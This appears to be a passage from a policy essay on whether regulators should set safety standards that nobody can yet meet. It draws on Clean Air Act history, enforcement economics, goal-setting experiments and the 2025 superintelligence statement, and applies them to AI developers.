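Developers who refuse to stop alone usually have something like the second case in mind. Their argument is serious, but it doesn't show that stopping is impossible. The careful developer can stop but believes that doing so would cause harm. It should have to defend that belief, including the assumption that it is the careful one, which each of the five probably makes about itself. A law binding all five would solve the problem among them, though it would not apply to developers abroad.

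The abstention argument is weakest when people depend on the activity. Justice Powell agreed with the decision against Union Electric but wrote separately about its possible consequences. The company said the available equipment was unreliable and would cost more than $500 million, plus over $120 million a year to finance and run. If the company was right and officials applied the law as written, a large part of Missouri would lose its electricity, which Powell thought could harm public health more than dirtier air would. He could not believe that anyone would allow this and supposed that the government would find some way to keep the plants running, although he saw no authority for that in the statute. In 2001 Scalia pointed to the clause on sources essential to public health as Congress's answer to such emergencies.

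Closing a power station hurts many of the people the safety standard was supposed to protect. Regulators can usefully ask whether stopping an AI system would do the same. If they keep a new model off the market, people are no worse off than before, though they may wait longer for benefits, possibly including medical treatments. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already rely on is more like cutting off the power. "Stop until it is safe" is therefore much easier to defend before an activity starts than after people have come to depend on it.

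### What a pass implies

A regulator who lowers a limit until firms can meet it also lets them say truthfully that they comply with the law. Customers, investors and jurors may take this to mean that the government has checked the product and found it safe. Suppose officials believe that the best available model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. If they set the limit at 5 percent because nobody can do better, the model becomes lawful and its maker respectable, but the danger is unchanged. People who defend a stricter limit on these grounds don't want the state to approve a risk that it considers unacceptable.

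Approval can also limit injured people's right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's full review. If approval under a weak standard blocked such suits, injured people could be worse off than with no standard.

Most victims of a catastrophe caused by an AI model would never have read its licence. This weakens the reply that a regulator can make clear what its approval means, for instance by stating in the licence that the holder follows the best current practice and that the product could still kill people. Governments already let shops sell cigarettes in packets with such warnings, but smokers see the packet and take most of the risk themselves.

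A strict standard can also imply approval if nobody enforces it. Officials who keep a limit of zero on the books while every plant runs have accepted the plants in practice, and have given the owners a good excuse, since nobody could have complied. So the worry about approval supports a strict standard only if the authority refuses permission, or at least records that the firm falls short. Missouri's variances did the latter by permitting Union Electric to exceed the limit for a year at a time, which nobody could mistake for a finding that its smoke was harmless.

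### Unwilling or unable

Some standards go unmet only because people are unwilling to meet them. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Utopophobia* (2020) that this unwillingness does not refute a requirement. He accepts that nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do. But on his account, a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. A man who is too selfish to stop dumping his rubbish by the roadside is easily able to stop in this sense. His selfishness explains why he will go on doing it, but it does not excuse him, even if everyone else is just as selfish.

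A developer that says it cannot pause usually hasn't shown that it is unable to in this sense. If its board ordered a training run to stop and kept to the order, the run would stop.

Union Electric's case was harder. The company said that it could not raise $500 million by selling bonds, because the sale depended on regulatory approval and public acceptance. It might have tried, persisted and still failed, because other people's unwillingness would have made it unable to raise the money. The same thing can happen inside an AI company. A chief executive can order a pause but be unable to make the company carry it out, because investors may replace her with someone who cancels it.

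Whether a standard is impossible to meet therefore depends partly on whom it addresses. Union Electric could not buy scrubbers on its own, but the company, its regulators and its customers might have been able to do so together. Likewise, five developers could all pause if they all tried, but none can make the other four pause.

Estlund gives an example of how a group can act wrongly when no member seems responsible. A patient needs an operation in which one surgeon, Slice, cuts and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Cutting without stitching would be worse than doing nothing. Neither surgeon intends to turn up, whatever the other does, so both go golfing and the patient dies. Slice can say that it would have been wrong to cut without Patch, Patch can say that there was no wound to stitch, and both are right. Developers in a race can make similar excuses. The group has plainly done something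 wrong, even if it is hard to name the duty that each member broke. A standard addressed to the whole group at least describes what its members should have done together.

Estlund asks what morality requires of people, but a legislator must also consider what people will actually do. In an example philosophers often discuss, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to accept and write the review, and he could. But if he accepts, he will never write it, so the editor had better ask someone else. A legislature that knows its officials will never enforce a limit is in the editor's position. It can still believe that firms ought to meet the limit but decide that a different law would protect people better.

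### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want governments to prohibit anyone from building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it (quoted by the institute's Chase Hardin, 2026, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

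AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 people had signed on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Prince Harry also signed.

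No developer meets either condition, and the second is outside developers' control because it requires public consent. The institute's own poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have been referring to the 5 percent who supported the current state of unregulated development, which is a different question.

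The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense", for a technology whose own developers say it has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Under this abstention argument, developers can comply today by not building superintelligence, and because the prohibition would apply to all of them, none would have to stop alone. Several signatories also argued that nobody needs superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary", since controllable AI tools could help people now. If he is right, people don't need superintelligence the way St. Louis needed electricity. Those who expect it to cure diseases that lesser tools cannot would object that people would die because of the delay.

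Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, criticised the statement as too vague to turn into policy. He also asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. If the proof has to come from the finished system, the first condition can never be met lawfully, and the prohibition is permanent even if its wording suggests otherwise. Supporters can answer that scientists might reach agreement step by step, from theory and from tests on weaker systems, much as drug companies learn a good deal about a medicine before they give it to a patient. But evidence from weaker systems may not carry over to a system that outperforms every human, which is the kind the statement would prohibit.

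The reply also works only if "safely" means something achievable. Bengio said researchers must work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Taken literally, this goal is like zero benzene, and no amount of research would reach it. The statement itself sets a lower standard, since scientists can agree that a bridge is safe without believing that it could never fall.

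The scope of the prohibition is somewhat unclear. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as AI "vastly more capable than humans", and a developer could meet the first definition well before the second. The statement also does not specify who would decide when scientists agree or the public has consented. A government that adopted it would have to appoint a body to decide, and developers would have the same reasons to lobby that body as the power companies had to lobby EPA.

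## How people and firms respond to a standard out of reach

Critics of unmeetable standards predict that firms will give up, hide their failures or lose respect for other rules, while defenders predict that firms will try harder. Economists have worked out what a firm would do if it cared only about costs, and psychologists have tested how people respond to targets that few can reach.

### When a stricter standard lowers safety

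Economists usually start by assuming that a firm treats fines as a business expense. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) describes the basic model, in which a firm complies only if compliance costs no more than the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it).

In 1979 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser asked how strict a standard should be when an agency cannot afford to enforce it fully. They concluded that the agency should usually choose a less strict standard than it would if it could make everyone comply. A stricter standard makes the firms that still comply safer, but it also pushes some firms into violation. In their model every violator pays the same fine, however far it falls short, so a firm that violates the standard saves money by taking no precautions at all.

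In *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (1989), the economist Carol Adaire Jones replied that this advice depends on how the penalty is structured. If the fine grows with the shortfall, a firm that cannot reach the standard still has a reason to get closer.

Suppose, for example, that reaching safety level q costs a firm k × q², where k is higher for firms that find safety more expensive. The industry has many firms, with values of k spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each violator faces a flat expected penalty of 4.

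If the standard is 2, even the firm with the highest costs can comply for 1 × 2² = 4, which is no more than the penalty, so every firm complies and average safety is 2. If the standard is 4, compliance costs 16k, which is 4 or less only for firms with k of one quarter or below. A quarter of the firms reach level 4 and the rest do nothing, so average safety falls from 2 to 1.

Now suppose that a firm expects to pay a fine of 2 for each unit by which it falls short of the standard. It will keep improving until the next bit of safety costs more than the fine it would avoid. At level q, extra safety costs 2kq per unit, so the firm stops at q = 1/k, or at the standard if it gets there first. The average safety level across all firms is 1 + ln(s), where s is the standard and ln is the natural logarithm.

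| Expected penalty | Average safety, standard of 2 | Average safety, standard of 4 | Standard of 4, if no firm can exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 4 for any violation | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Graduated, 2 per unit of shortfall | 1.69 | 2.39 | 2.10 |

The last column shows a standard that no firm can meet. Under the flat penalty, no firm can avoid the fine, so none spends anything on safety, and the fine becomes a fee for staying in business. The graduated penalty still produces an average of 2.10, but a standard of 3 would have produced the same average. The extra unit only adds 2 to every firm's expected fine.

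Jones found that U.S. agencies used many kinds of penalty. She thought that, given the inspection and penalty policies under recent environmental laws, agencies short of resources should make their standards stricter, the opposite of what Viscusi and Zeckhauser advised.

Her reply has limits. In the same example, raising the graduated standard from 2 to 4 does not change the behavior of firms with k above one half, because they had already stopped at 1/k. All of the improvement comes from firms that find safety cheap. Heyes reports this as a well-known feature of models in which the fine is proportional to the violation.

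The graduated penalty in the example is also larger, since a firm that does nothing under a standard of 4 expects to pay 8, twice the flat penalty. If expected penalties were capped at 4, the rate would have to fall to 1 per unit and average safety would be about 1.54. That is better than the flat penalty achieves with a standard of 4 but worse than with a standard of 2. Such caps are common. Heyes notes that many laws limit fines and that a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Some large companies put their riskiest work in subsidiaries with few assets.

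Firms can also fight the fine, as in a 1989 model by the economist Kambhu that Heyes describes. A stricter standard makes a violator's fine larger, so paying lawyers to reduce it becomes more worthwhile. If the lawyers get half of every fine cancelled, a firm that used to save 2 by adding a unit of safety now saves only 1. In the example above, the firm with the highest costs would then lower its safety level from 1 to 0.5. In Kambhu's model, relaxing a standard always makes violators cleaner, although Heyes points out that this result depends on the model's particular assumptions.

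There is some evidence of such effects outside the models. Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, cites an estimate that banning the legal disposal of used oil, and requiring people to reuse or recycle it, would lead to much more illegal dumping, which does more harm than the disposal it replaces. Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, argue that governments should set lower standards where enforcement is costly or officials are corrupt. They find that environmental standards tend to be lower in poorer and more corrupt countries. Their model predicts this pattern if governments act in the public interest, but the reason may simply be that people in richer countries want cleaner air.

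### What the model leaves out

The example's most important omission is invention. Each firm's cost of safety is fixed in the example, but a technology-forcing standard is meant to bring that cost down. Suppose engineers halve k for every firm. Under the flat penalty and the standard of 4, the share of firms that comply would rise from a quarter to half, and average safety would rise from 1 to 2, the same as under the easier standard. If engineers halved k again, every firm would comply and average safety would be 4. Under the standard of 2, average safety would stay at 2 after both inventions, and the firms would keep the savings.

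Whether a firm would pay for the research depends on how far behind it is. A firm with k of one quarter spends 1 to meet a standard of 2 and 4 to meet a standard of 4, so halving its costs saves it 0.5 under the easier standard and 2 under the stricter one. For a firm with k of 1, the same invention saves 2 under the easier standard but nothing under the stricter one, because compliance would still cost 8, twice the penalty. With a flat penalty, a very strict standard therefore encourages research at the best firms and discourages it at the worst. That may be worthwhile if the best firms' inventions spread.

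The model also assumes that firms violating the standard keep operating. If a government closed every firm below a standard that none can meet, the industry would shut down rather than operate at safety level zero. The model further assumes that firms care about the law only because of what it costs them, but many also care about it for other reasons.

### Targets that few people reach

An experiment can show whether people give up on a distant target even when nobody fines them for missing it. *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which managers on an executive business course ran a simulated airline. Teams of two or three set aircraft orders, hiring and fares each quarter. The researchers randomly assigned each team a profit target for ten simulated years. The moderate target was $60 million, the midpoint of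 the results in a pilot test. The high target was $315 million, which only about a tenth of the pilot players had reached. The teams played the ten years three times, and the researchers compared the final round for the 39 teams with usable results.

The high target did not reliably raise profits. The median team earned $6 million with the high target and more than $110 million with the moderate one, but the sample was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance. A few teams with the high target did extremely well, which raised the group's mean to $144 million. Only 19 percent of the teams with the high target reached or nearly reached it.

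In a second experiment, 59 students played alone for cash bonuses. This time the median profit was higher with the high target ($185 million) than with the moderate one ($138 million), but again the difference was not statistically significant. Profits also varied far more with the high target, with a standard deviation of $527 million against $115 million.

Before every round, the students answered questions about their commitment to the target. Commitment began at about the same level in both groups, but by the third round it averaged 6.1 on a ten-point scale in the moderate-target group and 4.0 in the high-target group. Students with the high target were also willing to take more risks, and they changed strategy more drastically from one quarter to the next.

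Gary and colleagues used these answers and the students' earlier profits to estimate what each student was aiming for. Students given the high target had lowered their goal by 47 percent but were still aiming for $438 million, compared with $117 million for the moderate group. This gives some support to keeping distant goals as aspirations, because people who lower such a goal by about half can still aim higher than they would with a modest one. In this case, though, aiming higher did not reliably produce better results.

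The wide spread of results may matter more for safety than the average does. An investor who owns shares in many companies can accept a lot of failures if one company succeeds enormously. Failed attempts to invent a scrubber are acceptable for a similar reason, since every power station can copy the one that works. But people who live next to a badly run chemical plant gain nothing from the excellent record of a plant in another state. A standard that leads firms to gamble on new methods is therefore more useful in research than in the daily operation of something dangerous.

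Neither experiment tested an impossible target, and both measured profit rather than safety. Other research is more favorable to difficult goals. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies in 1990, most of which found that specific, difficult goals improve performance on tasks such as solving anagrams, sewing and drilling. The benefit shrinks as tasks become more complex. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy, thinks safety goals should be ambitious but achievable. The loss of commitment among the airline players fits that view.

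### Lying about a near miss

Regulators often depend on firms to report their own performance. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether missing a goal makes people report falsely. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make words from seven letters. One group was told to do its best. The second had a goal of nine words per round, a level that only about a tenth of students in a pilot test had reached. The third had the same goal, and its members earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

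The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They put their workbooks and reports in separate sealed boxes and believed nobody could match the two. But every student had received a different set of letters in a final round, so the researchers could match the papers without knowing anyone's name.

In the do-your-best group, 10.5 percent of students claimed at least one success they had not had, compared with 22.7 percent of those with a goal and 30.2 percent of those with a goal and a monetary reward. The difference between the two goal groups was not statistically significant, so students seem to have been more likely to overclaim when they had a goal, even without money. The goals did not significantly increase the number of valid words.

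Most of the false claims came from students who had nearly succeeded. Some students with goals lied in some rounds and admitted failure in others. They averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5 in the rounds they reported honestly. Students with both a goal and a reward claimed nine words almost half the time when they had made exactly eight.

This complicates the argument that unmeetable standards corrupt reporting. If everyone is far below the standard, few are close enough to be tempted to misreport, and people may find it easy to admit a failure that everybody shares. The temptation may be greatest when the standard is just beyond current practice. A regulator who relaxes an impossible limit to slightly better than most firms achieve could leave many more firms just short of it, which could lead to more false reports.

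Later studies differ on how strong the effect is. Ordóñez and David Welsh concluded that people exhausted by one high goal after another may lose the strength to resist cheating, according to Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *The Potential Danger of Lofty Goals*. But when Keith (2018) repeated an American experiment with 101 people and five rounds of goals, *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior* reported no sign of the expected effect on unethical behaviour. People whose goals kept rising did consider them less fair and felt less committed to them.

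The kind of goal may also matter. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019) found in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* that harder outcome goals made unethical behaviour worse, while goals to learn how to do a task reduced it without lowering performance. For a safety standard that nobody can meet, this favours asking firms to find out why they fall short before asking them to certify a result.

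### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and use their full pollution controls only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers had struggled to meet the U.S. limit on nitrogen oxides and responded by faking compliance, which looks like an example of what critics of unmeetable standards fear.

The limit could be met, however. Researchers at West Virginia University had tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, but the third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within it. The BMW was larger and much more expensive, so its result does not prove that a cheap family car could have complied. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the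 limit and attract enough American customers. The obstacles were cost and convenience, and Volkswagen could also have stopped selling diesels in the United States, as it did after the scandal.

A weaker limit might have removed Volkswagen's reason to cheat, but it would also have made BMW's investment in cleaner exhaust look like a mistake. The case therefore supports testing cars on the road at least as much as relaxing the limit.

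The Volkswagen case also shows that the near-miss pattern from the word game may not hold for companies. Volkswagen's cars far exceeded the limit on the road. A student who made five words and claimed nine had to tell a bigger lie than one who had made eight, but Volkswagen could use the same software to hide a small excess or a huge one, and it had far more money to gain.

### Whether contempt spreads to other laws

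Fuller thought that people who have to treat ideals as duties may come to dislike duty altogether. In *Flouting the Law*, Nadler (2002) tested the related idea that a law people consider unjust makes them less willing to obey other laws. Participants who learned about laws they considered unjust were more willing to break unrelated laws in their everyday lives, including traffic, petty theft and copyright laws, than participants who learned about laws they considered just.

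People may not do what they say they plan to do, so a later study, *Moral Spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008), looked at behaviour in two experiments. In the first, participants read about a trial whose outcome supported, opposed or had nothing to do with their moral convictions. Those whose convictions were opposed were angrier, and more of them did not return a pen they had borrowed. In the second, participants who had recalled someone else's moral violation were more likely to cheat on a task than those who had recalled something neutral or something that made them angry.

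These results make it more plausible that disrespect for one rule can spread to others, but they concern injustice rather than impossibility. A person can think a limit of zero benzene is unrealistic without finding it immoral. The effect seems most likely among people held responsible for breaking an impossible rule, such as a plant manager who pays a fine for something she could not prevent. The effect may also be brief. Whether people take a pen minutes after reading about a trial is weak evidence of how an engineer will behave for years. The airline experiment is closer to the case of unmeetable standards, and in it people lost commitment to the distant target itself.

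### Firms that comply although they seldom pay

If firms obeyed pollution laws only when compliance cost less than the expected penalty, as economic models assume, they would violate most of them, because penalties are rare and small. Heyes cites figures from a 1988 paper by the economist Winston Harrington on Connecticut, where officials issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, which comes to less than $6 per violation when spread across all 800. Yet firms seemed to obey most of the time, which economists call the Harrington paradox. In the U.S. pulp and paper industry, for example, Cohen cites an average compliance rate of 75 percent between 1982 and 1985.

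Harrington's explanation was that agencies treat firms according to their records. An agency can let off a violator that passed its last inspection but threaten one that failed with the maximum penalty. A firm with a bad record has reason to comply both to avoid the penalty and to return to the group treated leniently. The agency can get a good deal of compliance this way while hardly ever collecting a fine.

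Sorting firms into lenient and strict groups does not help much when nobody can meet the standard. If no firm can pass an inspection, every firm ends up in the strict group and stays there, so the prospect of lenient treatment no longer motivates anyone. The agency would have to reward progress instead, for instance by moving a firm back into the lenient group once it had cut its emissions by a third.

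Heyes and Rickman described a different kind of leverage, in which an agency overlooks one violation in return for compliance elsewhere. Suppose a firm must obey two rules that would cost it 15 each, and the maximum penalty for breaking either is 10. If the agency punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the agency offers to ignore one violation as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm accepts, because complying costs it only 15.

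Officials can offer to overlook a firm's violation of one rule if it obeys another, and this offer would work even if the first rule were impossible to obey. An unmeetable standard can therefore help officials enforce an achievable one. But this is selective enforcement, and an official who can overlook violations in return for cleaner water can also do so in return for political support. Laws that allow private citizens to sue violators make such deals harder, because the agency cannot promise that nobody else will sue.

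Cohen lists other possible reasons why firms comply. Some overestimate their chance of an inspection, others care about their reputation with customers and neighbours, and many managers may think they should obey the law. These motives could persist when a standard is out of reach, since a manager who wants to do the right thing can still reduce emissions as far as possible.

The paradox may be smaller than it seems, because officials often count a firm as compliant until somebody proves otherwise. Cohen reports that in 1979 the U.S. General Accounting Office checked 921 pollution sources that officials believed were in compliance and found that only 200 were. Heyes gives a lower figure, 3 percent, from a report by the same office in the same year. In 1990 the office again warned that EPA was too optimistic in estimating that 86 percent of major air pollution sources were in compliance.

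A study by the White House Council on Environmental Quality estimated that 65 percent of industrial sources violated air pollution limits, but that they did so only 11 percent of the time and that their excess emissions amounted to 10 percent of the standards. Firms could therefore look lawless or law-abiding, depending on the measure. Such infrequent, small violations would be reassuring for a pollutant whose harm builds up gradually, but much less so for a hazard where a single lapse can cause serious harm.

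### Applying this to a few AI developers

Averages over a large industry can mislead when there are only five firms. Suppose the values of k for five frontier developers are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Under the flat penalty of 4, all five would meet a standard of 2. If the government raised the standard to 4, only the first would comply, and the other four would drop to zero. Under the graduated penalty, raising the standard would move the first developer from 2 to 4 and the second from 2 to about 3.3. The other three would stay where they were, the least safe of them at about 1.1. If a catastrophe is most likely to come from the least careful developer, the stricter standard would raise the average under the graduated penalty without reducing the main danger.

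A government could examine five developers much more closely than thousands of factories. It could set a separate improvement schedule for each, without having to guess the industry's costs from a formula. But frontier developers can afford excellent lawyers, so Kambhu's warning applies fairly strongly to them.

Measuring the shortfall is the harder problem. A regulator needs only a chimney monitor to fine a plant for each unit of excess sulphur dioxide, but nobody can measure how far an AI model falls short of being safe. The regulator could instead charge developers for each missing safeguard, but they would then add the cheapest safeguards first, whether or not those reduced the danger most.

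The reporting experiments apply only partly to developers. The students were anonymous and had nothing to lose, and Schweitzer and colleagues expected goals to cause less lying where others can see the results. A developer has employees who may speak out, and it may have outside testers. It also has much more at stake than $2 a round. The researchers suspected that people might respond differently to goals they had set themselves, as a developer does when it writes its own policy.

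Fines for breaking a standard can also discourage firms from reporting problems. Heyes gives the example of an oil tanker captain who can report a spill promptly, so that the clean-up can begin, or sail on and hope nobody traces it. If the penalty for spilling is too heavy, more captains will sail on. A developer that discovers dangerous behaviour in a model it has already released faces a similar choice. If nobody can meet the standard, every developer is already in breach, so a government that wants developers to report such discoveries would have to penalise hiding them much more heavily than breaching the standard.

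## What happened to unmeetable standards in United States air pollution law

The Clean Air Act of 1970, the law behind the Union Electric case, provides more than fifty years of evidence on what happens when standards are out of reach. In it, Congress set three requirements that nobody could meet at the time. Carmakers had to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent by the mid-1970s. EPA had to limit toxic air pollutants strictly enough to leave the public "an ample margin of safety". The states had to bring the air in every city within health limits, also by the mid-1970s.

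Carmakers missed the deadline for the exhaust limits, but by the early 1980s their new cars met two of the three. The EPA put off most of its duty to regulate toxic pollutants for twenty years, until Congress rewrote that duty. Many cities still violate the health limits, although their air is much cleaner than it was in 1970.

### Car exhaust

In 1965 Congress told officials to base exhaust limits on what was technically and economically feasible, according to the law review note *Federal Clean Air Policy*. Progress was slow. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, quoted a cabinet secretary's complaint that pollution technology tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls.

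Congress also had reason to doubt carmakers' claims about feasibility. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, tells how California decided in 1963 to require exhaust controls within a year of finding that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964 the car companies told the state that they could not install any before the 1967 models. In June the state approved four devices, three of them catalytic converters from firms outside the car industry. In August the car companies announced that they could equip the 1966 models with their own controls.

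The 1970 law limited emissions of hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) and carbon monoxide starting with the 1975 models, and of nitrogen oxides starting with the 1976 models. Cars had to meet these limits for 50,000 miles.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limits, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
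| Limits in the 1970 law | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim national limits, 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limits, 1975 models | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| National limits, 1981 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| National limits by 1999 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Congress allowed EPA's administrator to suspend the 1975 limits for a single year if a company had tried in good faith to meet them and had shown that the technology was unavailable, if a study by the National Academy of Sciences did not indicate otherwise, and if the delay was essential to the public interest or public health. Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) applied in 1972, and the administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all.

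His evidence was thin. Companies had tested about 500 cars, of which one had met both limits, and none had been driven the full 50,000 miles. EPA therefore predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor". For Ford it used about 0.8, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 by EPA's factor and pass, but 0.75 by the Academy's, nearly twice the limit. GM had done little testing of the most promising converter, so EPA calculated how GM cars without converters would perform with one that other companies had tested, mostly on Fords.

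### Who pays when a limit gives way at the last minute

The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to EPA in February 1973. In theory EPA could stop carmakers from selling any car that failed the standards, but about one American job in seven depended on car production, and the court thought the agency would "undoubtedly never" use this power. Muskie had told the Senate that he expected Congress to step in before the industry shut down.

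George Allen, an EPA official, argued that wrongly refusing a suspension was safer than wrongly granting one. If EPA refused and the companies then failed to meet the limits, it could still relax them. If it granted a suspension and the technology turned out to work, the companies would already have planned their cars around the weaker limits, and EPA could hardly reverse that.

The court replied that relaxing the limits at the last minute would hurt companies that had made more progress toward meeting them. Ford appeared to be ahead of GM in developing converters. If GM proved unable in 1974 to meet the limits, the government would probably relax them to a level GM could reach. By then Ford would have tooled up to build cars that met the stricter limits, and those cars would accelerate less well and burn more fuel than its rivals'. A company that foresaw this would have good reason not to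 develop the technology first. The judges also doubted that a year's delay would do much environmental harm, since the 1974 models already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon than uncontrolled cars. If buyers disliked the 1975 models and kept their old cars longer, the stricter limits might even increase pollution.

This objection to unmeetable standards is more specific than Fuller's. When nobody believes a threat, firms have to guess when the government will back down, and the firm that takes the law most seriously loses the most when that happens. The court thought that a limited "safety valve" made it easier to hold firm on the final limits, and it warned that its ruling gave no support to further suspensions. It did not conclude that Congress should have asked for less.

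The applications for suspension also gave EPA information it would otherwise have lacked. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the technical assessments and hearings that EPA held between 1972 and 1975 to decide on suspensions. The agency could order companies to hand over their test results, and it also heard from converter makers, who had an interest in contradicting the car companies. One maker, Engelhard, said its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles. Ford answered that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy.

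### The converter arrives

Ruckelshaus held new hearings and granted the one-year suspension on 11 April 1973. His ruling, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), notes that every carmaker still said converters could not achieve the statutory limits, but that Ford and GM now thought they could fit converters to all their California cars. Ruckelshaus therefore set interim limits that would require converters on every 1975 car sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, and looser limits elsewhere. He worried mainly that a shortage of parts or a fault in assembly could halt production if the companies introduced converters everywhere at once.

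Time reported that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called the decision "capitulation", while GM's chairman said he was dismayed at how strict it was. According to the magazine, EPA expected only 10 percent of the 1975 cars sold outside California to need converters, but Dexter writes that most new cars sold in the United States that year had them. Even the relaxed limits were about 83 percent below the emissions of an uncontrolled car.

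A catalytic converter is a canister in a car's exhaust system. Its inside is coated with metals such as platinum, which help pollutants react to form less harmful gases. Lead ruins the coating, so EPA required petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol. The first converters removed hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but not nitrogen oxides. The later three-way converter removes all three, as long as a sensor keeps the mixture at about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. Early in 1975 a GM vice president called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In 1976 a Volvo fitted with one passed certification at the original limits for all three pollutants.

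The standard that the whole industry had called impossible proved possible six years after Congress adopted it, at least for a four-cylinder car. Dexter gives much of the credit to chemical companies, which developed the core technology, and to Volvo and Saab, which adopted it because rising costs in Sweden were hurting their American sales and they wanted a technical advantage. He thinks that without foreign competitors, nobody might have shown that the device could be mass-produced, and the government might have weakened the limits.

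Meanwhile the government kept postponing the deadline. The Congressional Record (1973) shows that when the Senate debated a further one-year delay in December 1973, Senator William Scott asked for two years. Congress granted one year in 1974. In March 1975 Ruckelshaus's successor, Russell Train, granted another, partly because converters seemed to give off sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress rewrote the timetable, keeping the original hydrocarbon limit but postponing it to the 1980 models. It also postponed the carbon monoxide limit to the 1981 models, with waivers for some cars. Carmakers met both limits about five or six years late.

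For nitrogen oxides, Congress relaxed the limit itself, from 0.4 grams to 1.0, and carmakers met the weaker limit in 1981. Congress restored the 0.4 limit in 1990, and it took effect with mid-1990s models, nearly twenty years after the Volvo had met it. This is some of the best evidence in this history for postponing a standard instead of lowering it. It isn't conclusive, because nitrogen oxides were the hardest of the three pollutants to remove from larger engines. There was also a respectable reason to relax the limit, since Ruckelshaus told Congress in 1973 that newer medical evidence showed it to be unreasonably strict.

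*Converting the masses* (EPOnline, 1999) reported that new cars were 97 percent cleaner than in 1970, but that the average American drove twice as far. It concluded that extra traffic and large trucks and vans had largely offset the gain. That seems too pessimistic for cars, since a car that is 97 percent cleaner per mile and travels twice as far still emits 94 percent less. It seems more plausible for trucks. The D.C. Circuit had exempted light trucks from the 1975 car limits, ruling that Congress had meant those limits only for passenger cars, and in later decades Americans bought far more light trucks for everyday driving.

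### Toxic air pollutants

Section 112 of the same law covered pollutants that could cause death or serious illness even in small amounts, such as asbestos and mercury. EPA first had to list a substance as hazardous. It then had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 to make them final. Existing plants had to comply within 90 days unless EPA gave them a waiver of up to two years. Citizens could sue if EPA missed its deadlines, but Congress let EPA decide which substances to list.

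EPA assumed that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, and Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, unlike the parts of the law about new factories, did not mention cost. Read literally, Section 112 seemed to require zero emissions of carcinogens such as benzene and vinyl chloride. No administrator wanted to enforce that, because it would have closed whole industries.

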